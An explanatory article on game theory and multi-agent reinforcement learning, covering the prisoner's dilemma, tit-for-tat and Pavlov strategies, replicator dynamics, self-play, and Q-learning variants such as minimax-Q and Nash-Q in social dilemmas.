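# Self-play and the evolution of cooperation among reinforcement learning agents

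## Social dilemmas, learning agents and self-play

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed is called its policy. When the task is a game, the agent also needs someone to play with. In self-play, one learning policy plays all the roles or plays copies of itself, so the opposition improves as fast as the learner does. Programs that learned this way play chess and Go far better than any person.

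Unlike chess and Go, most dealings between people, firms or animals are not pure conflict. Two fishing fleets that share a stock of fish both gain if both hold back, but each gains more if only the other does. Learning agents in such situations sometimes end in mutual defection and sometimes in stable cooperation. Political scientists and biologists began studying a version of this problem around 1980, using simple evolved strategies. Machine-learning researchers followed, and as of 2026 the agents in the experiments include language models. Nearly all of this work uses the same few ideas from game theory and learning theory.

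### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the better choice whatever the co-player does, but if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are better off if all cooperate. A two-player social dilemma can arise only in a general-sum game,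 where the payoffs need not cancel out and both players can gain or both can lose.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies (one per player) from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player would gain 5 − 3 = 2 by switching to defection while the other kept cooperating. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that matches the vocabulary of game theory to that of reinforcement learning, uses this gain to measure how far a pair of cooperating policies is from equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and this one gives the players the lowest combined payoff of any outcome in the game.

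### Repetition and patience

Repeating the game lets players base each move on earlier ones, but this can sustain cooperation only if there is no known last round. If both players know the game lasts 100 rounds, they both defect in round 100 because there are no later rounds to influence. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

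The usual model is the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a payoff t rounds from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same payoff now. γ can represent patience or the chance that the game continues for another round.

Suppose both players use grim trigger, which cooperates until the co-player defects once and then defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns

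3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ),

while a player who defects now earns 5 and then 1 in every later round:

5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Cheating gains 2 today and loses 2 in every round after that, so the later rounds together must count for at least as much as the current one.

Tit-for-tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates first and then repeats the co-player's last move. It needs a more patient co-player than grim trigger does to sustain cooperation, because it punishes a single defection for only one round. A player who faces it can defect, cooperate during the punishment, and then defect again. Alternating in this way earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − γ²), which beats the 3/(1 − γ) from steady cooperation whenever γ is below 2/3. Here are the totals against a tit-for-tat co-player.

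| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 2/3 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's own last move, so the player only ever faces two situations, a co-player about to cooperate or one about to defect. The three columns cover every consistent way of handling these situations, so no other plan does better. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium when γ is at least 2/3.

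When γ is above 2/3, a player whose co-player has just defected does better to forgive than to retaliate. At γ = 0.8, forgiving restores mutual cooperation, worth 15 to the player, while retaliating starts a feud worth 13.89. The equilibrium therefore depends on a threat that a player maximizing its return would not carry out. Grim trigger does not have this weakness, because once both players are defecting forever, neither can gain by stopping.

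Garrido-Merchán cautions that an experimenter who reports defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may have measured only the threshold of 1/2, not any property of the learning algorithm. The discount factor γ is set in a configuration file, and papers do not always draw attention to it.

The thresholds determine when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but defecting in every round is also an equilibrium at every discount factor. The folk theorem shows that there are many others. If some mixture of the four outcomes gives each player a higher average payoff than it could secure against a hostile co-player, then sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure 1, so 3 each is an equilibrium payoff, but so is 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other, which is nearly as unequal as an equilibrium can be in this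 game.

Knowing that the agents reached an equilibrium therefore tells us little unless we also know which equilibrium their learning rule led to. Memory matters as much as patience. A policy that ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection, but one bit of memory is enough for grim trigger or tit-for-tat, so an experiment that compares an algorithm with memory to one without it mostly measures the effect of memory.

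### Markov games and two ways of learning

Games with more going on than a two-by-two matrix need a more general description. Researchers mostly use the Markov game, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, define by five ingredients:

- a set of states s;
- a set of actions for each agent i;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after the joint action a, which lists every agent's action;
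- a reward Rᵢ(s, a) for each agent;
- a discount factor γ.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma the state is the history of moves so far. In a harvesting game on a grid it would be the position of every agent and every apple. Agent i's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and the value of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on, given everyone's policies:

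Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ].

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards.

Q-learning estimates the Q-values of the best policy from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

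where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The agent then favours the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods skip this detour and adjust the policy's own parameters θ (in practice the weights of a neural network) in the direction that raises expected reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ].

In words: make an action more probable in proportion to how well it turned out.

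Both rules were developed for a single agent in a fixed environment. An agent that applies them unchanged among other agents is called a naive learner, because it improves its own reward while treating the others as a fixed part of the environment. This is correct as long as the others really are fixed. Against an unchanging tit-for-tat player at γ = 0.6, the game becomes a single-agent problem with two states, whose optimal values are 7.81 when the co-player is about to cooperate and 4.69 when it is about to defect. Q-learning with enough exploration will find the best reply, which is to alternate between defection and cooperation. But when the co-player also learns, the transition rule and the rewards change during learning, and the proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies. Du and colleagues list this non-stationarity among the basic difficulties of the field, since each agent's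 improvement changes the environment for all the others.

### What counts as self-play

The literature uses "self-play" for several training arrangements, and in a social dilemma the differences matter.

In strict self-play, one policy controls every player, and the experience of all players updates the same parameters. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) calls this naive self-play and identifies it as the oldest and simplest form. The policy never encounters behaviour that differs from its own, apart from the randomness in its choices.

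Separate learners trained together each have their own parameters and reward. Even if they start from identical code, they can develop different roles, and one can learn to exploit another. Most experiments on learning in social dilemmas use some version of this setup.

In a third arrangement, the learner plays earlier versions of itself or a population of other policies. In δ-uniform self-play, the program stores a copy of the policy after every episode and draws opponents at random from these copies. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, generated its practice games with the best version found so far, according to *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020). Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep an explicit population and repeatedly add a new policy trained against a chosen mixture of the existing members. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) argues that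 this variety can make the new policy more robust than training against itself would.

### Why self-play suits two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play implicitly relies on a property of these games established by the minimax theorem. Each game has a value v such that one player has a policy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the other has a policy that concedes at most v on average against any opponent. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each policy guarantees its player this result.

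Suppose two laboratories find different equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game with value v. If the first player's policy from one laboratory plays the second player's policy from the other, the first earns at least v and the second concedes at most v, so the result is exactly v. This pair is also an equilibrium because neither player can improve on that result. Equilibria in these games are therefore interchangeable and all have the same value, and a policy in equilibrium with its own copy is also safe against opponents it did not train with. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that two-player zero-sum Markov games also have a value and that repeatedly updating the state values converges to it.

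Self-play policies can still fail to converge to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* describes how a learner that always plays against its latest version oscillates in this game without settling. Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play on matching pennies, a rule in which each learner best responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves. After 20,000 steps, the share of heads over training was 0.5025 for both learners, very close to the equilibrium. But at every step, including the last, each learner's policy was a pure move that an informed opponent could beat every time.

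*TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source study of training for the video game StarCraft II, describes practising against old versions of an agent as a sampling approximation to fictitious self-play, which gives the practice a theoretical basis. So the difficulty in zero-sum games lies in the method, since there is a single number to aim at and known procedures reach it.

### What changes in general-sum games

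When both players in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with discount factor γ = 0.8 can choose only between two policies, tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, their discounted total payoffs form a new matrix.

| | Co-player uses tit-for-tat | Co-player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **Always defect** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria of this reduced game, one worth 15 to each player and the other worth 5. Combining a policy from one pair with a policy from the other gives one player 4 and the other 9, and is not an equilibrium. The game has no value that a policy can guarantee, and a learner that scores well against its own copy has shown only that the two do well together.

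The matrix also gives a simple example of the moving-target problem. If the co-player uses tit-for-tat with probability q, then tit-for-tat is the better reply when q exceeds 1/7, and defection is better below that. As the co-player learns, q changes, so the better reply can change. The co-player's better reply depends on the first learner in the same way.

Learners also do not reliably find the better of two equilibria. Garrido-Merchán shows this for the stag hunt, in which two hunters get 4 each for hunting a stag together, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. The learners revise their choices one at a time and occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rare, the pair spends nearly all its time (99.995% at the lowest noise level computed) hunting hares for 3 each, because this is the safer choice with an unreliable partner. More training does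 not help, since the learning rule itself leads them to hunt hares.

That result depends on the payoffs. In the tit-for-tat matrix above, tit-for-tat is both the safer and the better choice, and the same noisy rule would favour it. But the matrix applies only when both policies are already available, and a learner that starts from random behaviour has to discover reciprocity first.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic, memoryless learning rule can find an equilibrium in every game if each learner knows only its own payoffs. The theorem does not apply to rules with some memory and randomness, so it limits simple learners rather than learning in general. Even if a rule always found an equilibrium, it would still be unclear which one it would find in games with several.

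The guarantee fails even in zero-sum games once a third player joins, because two players can then gain by ganging up on the third. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) starts from this problem and warns that research based on two-player zero-sum games may miss important social abilities altogether.

### The simplest failure

The prisoner's dilemma played once shows a naive learner failing in a few lines of algebra. Let player 1 cooperate with probability p₁ and player 2 with probability p₂. Player 1's expected payoff is

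u₁ = 3p₁p₂ + 0·p₁(1 − p₂) + 5(1 − p₁)p₂ + 1·(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ + 4p₂ − p₁p₂.

A naive learner treats p₂ as a constant and follows the slope in its own probability:

∂u₁/∂p₁ = −(1 + p₂).

This slope lies between −1 and −2, so player 1 drifts towards defection whatever the co-player does, and drifts faster the more the co-player cooperates. By symmetry, player 2 does the same. Two learners that start at p = 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.01 reach full defection after 64 updates, and their expected payoff falls from 2.89 to 1. If the policy is a neural network with a sigmoid output, the slope is multiplied by p₁(1 − p₁), which slows the drift near the extremes but does not reverse it.

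The damage arises because each learner's gradient includes its own gain from cooperating less but not the other player's larger loss. Player 1's payoff changes with p₂, player 2's probability of cooperating, at the rate 4 − p₁, which is at least 3. So when player 2 becomes a little less cooperative, its own payoff rises at a rate of at most 2, while player 1's falls at a rate of at least 3.

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved that when two players with two actions each use gradient ascent, either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or, if the strategies keep changing, their average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so players using gradient ascent learn to defect.

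Using one policy for both players does not by itself produce cooperation. Let p be the policy's probability of cooperating. An ordinary policy gradient credits each player's payoff only to that player's own move, and the two contributions add up to −2(1 + p), which again favors defection. A program that differentiated the common payoff u(p, p) = 1 + 3p − p² through both players' moves would instead get 3 − 2p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the policy would learn to cooperate fully. The two programs differ only in which moves they credit for which rewards. The cooperative policy would, however, earn 0 against any defector it met outside training.

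Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not make it likely. A naive learner facing a fixed tit-for-tat player will learn to cooperate if γ is above 2/3 and it explores enough. But when two untrained learners play each other, each faces a co-player that chooses more or less at random, regardless of past moves. Against such a co-player, the slope after every history favors defection, as it does in the one-shot game. Both learners can therefore move far toward defection before either reciprocates enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other.

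## Evolved strategies and the first learning agents, 1980 to 2007

Two untrained learners tend to defect before either can discover reciprocity. The first computer studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma avoided this problem because people wrote the strategies and the computer only scored them. Political scientists and biologists then asked which strategies would spread in a population, and whether selection could produce them from random starting strategies. In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers began studying agents that learned only from their own rewards.

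### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported a tournament among 14 programs, most of them written by game theorists. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won, finishing ahead of an entry that built a statistical model of its co-player and calculated the best long-run reply.

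*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a second round of the tournament, which tit-for-tat also won. The 62 entrants had seen the results of the first round and could prepare for them. They knew only that each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so they could not reason backward from a known final move.

Tit-for-tat came first without outscoring any co-player within a match. It defects only after its co-player has, so it finishes level or at most 5 points behind. It had the highest average score because it earned close to 3 points a round with most co-players.

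Tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament depended partly on luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. Otto Borufsen's entry, a version of tit-for-tat with extra rules for escaping mutual defection, won 31%. Tit-for-tat also faced a cooperative field, with a cooperation rate of 75%, since many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with strategies like it.

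Tit-for-tat loses its lead in less friendly conditions. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's entry came tenth and tit-for-tat finished below it. In a field of 272 strategies, tit-for-tat finished outside the top sixteen, eleven of which had been produced by automated training. The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocal strategies score well against each other, but they only weakly support the claim that tit-for-tat is the best of them.

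### Selection in a population

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton applied the idea to evolution in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), where points represent offspring. If each round is followed by another with probability 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average, and the row strategy's expected totals are as follows:

| | Meets tit-for-tat | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
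| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

A single individual playing either strategy cannot invade a population playing the other. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players gets 14 where they get 30, and a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gets 9 where they get 10. The second result makes it hard to explain how cooperation began. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that tit-for-tat newcomers may arrive in clusters, for instance as relatives. If a fraction p of the newcomers' meetings are with each other, they earn 30p + 9(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the defectors' 10 once p is above 1/21.

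For a population that mixes at random, the standard tool is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. If xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ its average payoff and f̄ the average over everyone, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average, at a rate proportional to that share. With two strategies, the first strategy's share x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference between its payoff and the second's.

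In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, so

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

This is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators die out from any mixed starting point. The factor −(1 + x) is the same slope that drives a naive learner to defect.

Now let x be the share of tit-for-tat players in the ten-round game. They earn 30x + 9(1 − x) and the defectors earn 14x + 10(1 − x), which gives

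dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1).

Tit-for-tat takes over if it starts with more than 1/17 of the population, about 6%, and dies out if it starts with less. This threshold is slightly higher than the 1/21 for a cluster because in a mixed population the defectors also meet tit-for-tat players and profit from them. For an expected n rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/197 at 100 rounds. Longer games lower the threshold but never to zero, so tit-for-tat always needs some minimum share to spread.

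### Strategies from random strings

The replicator equation only changes how common each existing strategy is. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used a genetic algorithm to test whether reciprocity could arise without being present at the start. This search method copies, recombines and mutates strings of symbols.

Each strategy based its move on the previous three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and each strategy specified C or D for every one. Six more symbols encoded an assumed history for the opening moves. Strings of 70 symbols allow 2⁷⁰ strategies, about 10²¹. Axelrod started with twenty random strings and played each in 151-move games against eight programs that represented the whole second tournament. Strategies with higher scores had more offspring, and the process ran for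 50 generations.

In most of the forty runs, the population ended up making the same choice as tit-for-tat 95% of the time. In eleven runs it did substantially better, with a median score above 450, compared with 428 for tit-for-tat. These populations had evolved strategies that defected on the first move, then used the co-player's reaction to decide how to continue. They exploited the one program that could be exploited and returned to cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod thought that such strategies would probably do badly elsewhere, since they were adapted to eight fixed opponents.

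Axelrod came closer to self-play in ten further runs, where he removed the fixed opponents and had the twenty strategies play only one another. Cooperation fell at first, because random strategies mostly ignore what the other player does, and defection is the best reply to a player who does not respond. After ten or twenty generations the trend reversed. Some strategies had begun to reciprocate, and they spread because they did well with each other and lost little to defectors.

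A population can recover from mutual defection where a pair of gradient learners may not. If every pair plays a 151-move game, a single tit-for-tat player among nineteen defectors totals 2,850 points, and each defector totals 2,873. Two tit-for-tat players among eighteen defectors total 3,153 each, and each defector totals 2,877. Mutation therefore only has to produce two reciprocators in the same generation. Two gradient learners have only one policy each, so both must change at the same time.

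### Mistakes, and a rival to tit-for-tat

Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident. Suppose two players with the same strategy are cooperating, and the first defects by accident in round 2. The table lists the first player's move, then the second's.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two tit-for-tat players** | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| **Two grim-trigger players** | CC | DC | CD | DD | DD |
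| **Two Pavlov players** | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts the cycle. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise, so two Pavlov players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. According to calculations in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, when errors are rare, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time over a long game, while two Pavlov players almost always cooperate.

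Forgiveness also helps. Sigmund's (1998) survey of these simulations, *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation*, describes a generous tit-for-tat that leaves some defections unpunished. With the usual payoffs, it can forgive at most one defection in three. A player who defects once gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round if punished, so forgiving more often would make defection profitable.

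Tit-for-tat has another weakness that appears even without errors. Unconditional cooperators do exactly as well as tit-for-tat players when there are no defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance. In the ten-round game, a defector earns 50 from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit-for-tat player, while cooperators and tit-for-tat players earn 30 from each other. Once the share of tit-for-tat falls below 5/9, defectors can invade.

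Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found a strategy that solves both problems. For *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), they ran long simulations of mutation and selection among probabilistic strategies, whose chance of cooperating depended on both players' last moves. Pavlov-like strategies did best. Besides repairing mistakes, Pavlov limits the spread of unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it earns 5 and keeps defecting because the two players' moves differed.

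However, Pavlov cannot start cooperation among defectors. Against a steady defector it alternates between cooperation and defection, averaging 0.5 points a round while the defector averages 3. Sigmund therefore calls tit-for-tat a catalyst, a strategy that drives out the defectors and then gives way to Pavlov. *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?* (Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg, 2007) reports a similar result for finite populations with errors. Selection favoured Pavlov when the benefit of cooperation was high enough and unconditional defection otherwise. It never favoured tit-for-tat, but the presence of tit-for-tat lowered the benefit that Pavlov needed.

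This result depends on the payoffs. Sigmund gives the condition for Pavlov as P + T < 2R, meaning that the payoff for mutual defection plus the payoff for lone defection must be less than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two sides are equal. A player who defects once against Pavlov gets 5 and then 1 instead of 3 twice, so defecting gives a slightly higher discounted total at any discount factor below 1. In very long games, a variant that is slightly less likely to cooperate after mutual defection breaks the tie. The timing of moves also matters. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that if players take turns and sometimes make mistakes, no cooperative equilibrium with one-round memory is evolutionarily stable.

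### When learning follows the same equation

Selection changes how many individuals use a strategy, while learning changes how often one individual uses it. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997) that, for one simple learning rule, the same mathematics describes both.

The rule needs payoffs between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action a and receives payoff u, it moves the probability pₐ of that action a small fraction θu of the way towards 1 and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion:

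pₐ ← pₐ + θu(1 − pₐ), and p_b ← p_b − θu p_b for every other action b.

The agent knows neither the game nor the co-player's move. Every positive payoff makes the chosen action more likely, so an action loses ground only when others bring larger rewards. Write Uₐ for the average payoff of action a, and Ū for the average payoff under the agent's current probabilities. With probability pₐ the agent takes action a and raises pₐ by θUₐ(1 − pₐ) on average; with probability p_b it takes some other action b and lowers pₐ by θU_b pₐ. Adding these up gives an expected change of

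θ pₐ (Uₐ − Ū),

which is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares. Divide the prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 5 and let both players cooperate half the time. Cooperation then earns 0.3 on average and defection 0.6, and the probability of cooperating falls by 0.075θ per round.

As the steps become very small, the learner's random path over any fixed period approaches the path of the equation. So a learner of this kind that chooses afresh in each one-shot prisoner's dilemma will defect, for the same reason that a population would. The result for tit-for-tat also carries over, provided that the learner's two actions are "play tit-for-tat" and "always defect" and it updates once per repeated game. It does not carry over to an agent that adjusts each move separately and cannot choose tit-for-tat as a single action.

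The likeness also holds only for a limited time. A learner with a fixed step size eventually settles on a single action, even in games where the replicator equation cycles forever. Other learning rules follow different equations. In 2003, Karl Tuyls and colleagues showed that when a Q-learning agent picks better actions more often but not always, the replicator equation gains a term that pushes the agent towards choosing all actions equally often. Evolutionary results can therefore suggest how learners will behave, but those predictions have to be checked for each learning rule.

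### Q-learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained Q-learners against a fixed tit-for-tat player and then against each other. Each learner had its own value estimates and its own rewards. Most earlier work had been on single agents, teams with a common reward, or zero-sum games.

All the Q-learners found the best reply to tit-for-tat, as expected against a fixed co-player. They all had difficulty against another learner, because it kept changing and, unlike tit-for-tat, had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation.

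Sandholm and Crites varied three features of the learners:

- how many past rounds the learner could see;
- whether it stored its estimates in a table, with one entry for each recent history, or in a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary forward and can in principle use events from any distance back;
- how long it went on exploring, that is, trying moves it currently rated as inferior.

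Longer histories, tables rather than networks, and longer exploration worked best, though none of them made two learners cooperate reliably. Memory was bound to help, since reciprocity depends on it. The network's poor performance is more surprising, because it could represent everything a table could. A likely reason is that each update to a network changes its estimates for many histories at once, instead of a single table entry, while the co-player is changing too.

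Learners have to explore for a long time and then stop. If a co-player has already learned tit-for-tat but still moves at random a fraction ε of the time, and the discount factor is 0.9, then defecting once gains 2 − ε/2 now and loses 0.9 × 3(1 − ε) in the next round. The loss exceeds the gain only while ε is below about 0.32. Above that, steady cooperation is not the best reply even to a co-player that reciprocates. But a learner that stops exploring early is left with estimates from when its co-player was close to random, and those estimates favour defection.

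The size of the payoffs also affects the outcome. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vassiliades and Christodoulou, 2010) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for payoffs that encouraged learners to cooperate while keeping the game a valid prisoner's dilemma, and quickly found some. A cooperation rate measured with a single set of payoffs therefore reflects those payoffs as much as it reflects Q-learning. Proofs from the 2020s give conditions under which simple Q-learners cooperate.

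### Missing the best outcome without any conflict

Learning agents can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. One reason, which Sałustowicz, Wiering and Schmidhuber (1998) pointed out, is that a single reward for the whole team makes it hard to tell which agents earned it. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied two-agent teams of this kind in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). In their "climbing game", each player chooses an action, and both receive the number in the cell of the payoff table where the two actions meet.

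| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11. But against a co-player that still moves at random, row 1 averages −6.3 and row 3 averages 1.7, so the row player learns to prefer row 3, and the column player likewise prefers column 3. From the resulting 5, the row player can improve to 6 by moving to row 2, and the column player can then improve to 7 by moving to column 2. They stay there because reaching 11 would require both to move at once, and either one moving alone gets −30.

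Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, which track only their own actions, with joint-action learners, which also observe the co-player's actions and estimate a value for every pair of actions. The extra information helped less than one might expect, because even a joint-action learner that has correctly valued the top-left cell at 11 still weighs that value by how often its co-player currently chooses column 1.

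Claus and Boutilier tried optimism as one remedy, having agents rate an action during exploration partly by the best result it could bring. This is reasonable in a team, where the best result for one agent is the best for all. It backfires in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection has a higher maximum payoff (5) than cooperation (3).

### Computing an equilibrium at every state

Another line of work gave up treating the co-player as part of the environment and built game theory into the update itself. Michael Littman's minimax-Q, from *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1994), handles two-player zero-sum games. The agent keeps a value Q(s, a, o) for each combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o. Where ordinary Q-learning uses the value of its best next action, minimax-Q uses the most the agent can guarantee by randomising:

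V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o).

Littman tested minimax-Q on a small soccer game played on a grid. Policies from ordinary Q-learning lost every game to a challenger trained to beat them, because their moves were predictable. Minimax-Q policies, which can randomise, won more than a third of their games against challengers trained the same way.

The same caution works badly in a social dilemma. Cooperation guarantees a payoff of 0 and defection guarantees 1, so minimax-Q always defects, even against tit-for-tat. At a discount factor of 0.9, it earns a total of 14 against tit-for-tat, whereas always cooperating would earn 30.

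Junling Hu and Michael Wellman extended the idea to general-sum games in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003). A Nash-Q agent observes everyone's actions and rewards and keeps Q-values for all players. At each new state s′ it treats these values as the payoff matrix of a one-shot game, computes a Nash equilibrium of that game, and uses each player's equilibrium payoff as the value of s′:

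Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ NashQᵢ(s′) ],

where a is now the joint action of all players. The trouble is that the matrix may have several equilibria. Take the iterated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, and let the state be the last pair of moves. If every state starts with the same value, the matrix at each state is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma plus a constant. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, so updating all the states together leaves their values equal, and Nash-Q settles on permanent defection, worth 10.

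But another set of values is just as consistent. Let the state after mutual cooperation be worth 30 and every other state 10. Mutual cooperation now gives each player 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30. Lone defection gives 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, lone cooperation gives 9 and mutual defection gives 10. These are the payoffs in the table of tit-for-tat and defection above, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. An agent that cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after anything else is playing grim trigger, and recalculating the values under this strategy leaves them unchanged. The solution agents reach depends on the starting values and on the rule for choosing among equilibria. If two agents choose different equilibria, the one that cooperates gets 9 and the one that defects gets 14.

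Hu and Wellman knew about the problem, and their convergence proof excludes it by assumption. The proof requires one of two conditions to hold throughout learning. Either every matrix has an equilibrium that gives all players their highest payoff in the matrix, or every matrix has one in which each player would gain if another deviated. The agents must also always use equilibria of that kind. The iterated prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition because there is no consistent way to give both players their maximum at every state. Permanent defection meets the second, so the proof covers that solution but not grim trigger.

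### The dispute over the field's aims

By the early 2000s, new algorithms commonly came with a proof or experiment showing convergence to an equilibrium. Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager objected in *If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2007) that researchers rarely explained why this was the right goal. *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*, a later survey, takes up their division of the field into five agendas. A study of learning in games might be trying

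- to compute equilibria, with learning as the numerical method;
- to describe how people or animals learn;
- to find learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, so that no player would gain by switching to another rule;
- to design learners for a team with a common goal;
- to design a learner that earns a high reward for its owner among other learners.

Convergence to equilibrium is essential to the first of these and may be irrelevant to the last. Agents that settle into mutual defection have converged, but they earn less than they would by cooperating. Powers and Shoham had proposed a more demanding standard in 2004. Against a chosen class of opponents, a learner should do nearly as well as the best reply. Against any opponent, it should get close to the payoff it could guarantee itself. Against a copy of itself, it should get at least the payoff of an equilibrium that no other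 equilibrium improves on for both players. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with patient players, this means at least about 1 a round against anyone and, if the copies share the gains equally, 3 a round in self-play. Minimax-Q meets only the first of these two requirements, and an unconditional cooperator meets only the second.

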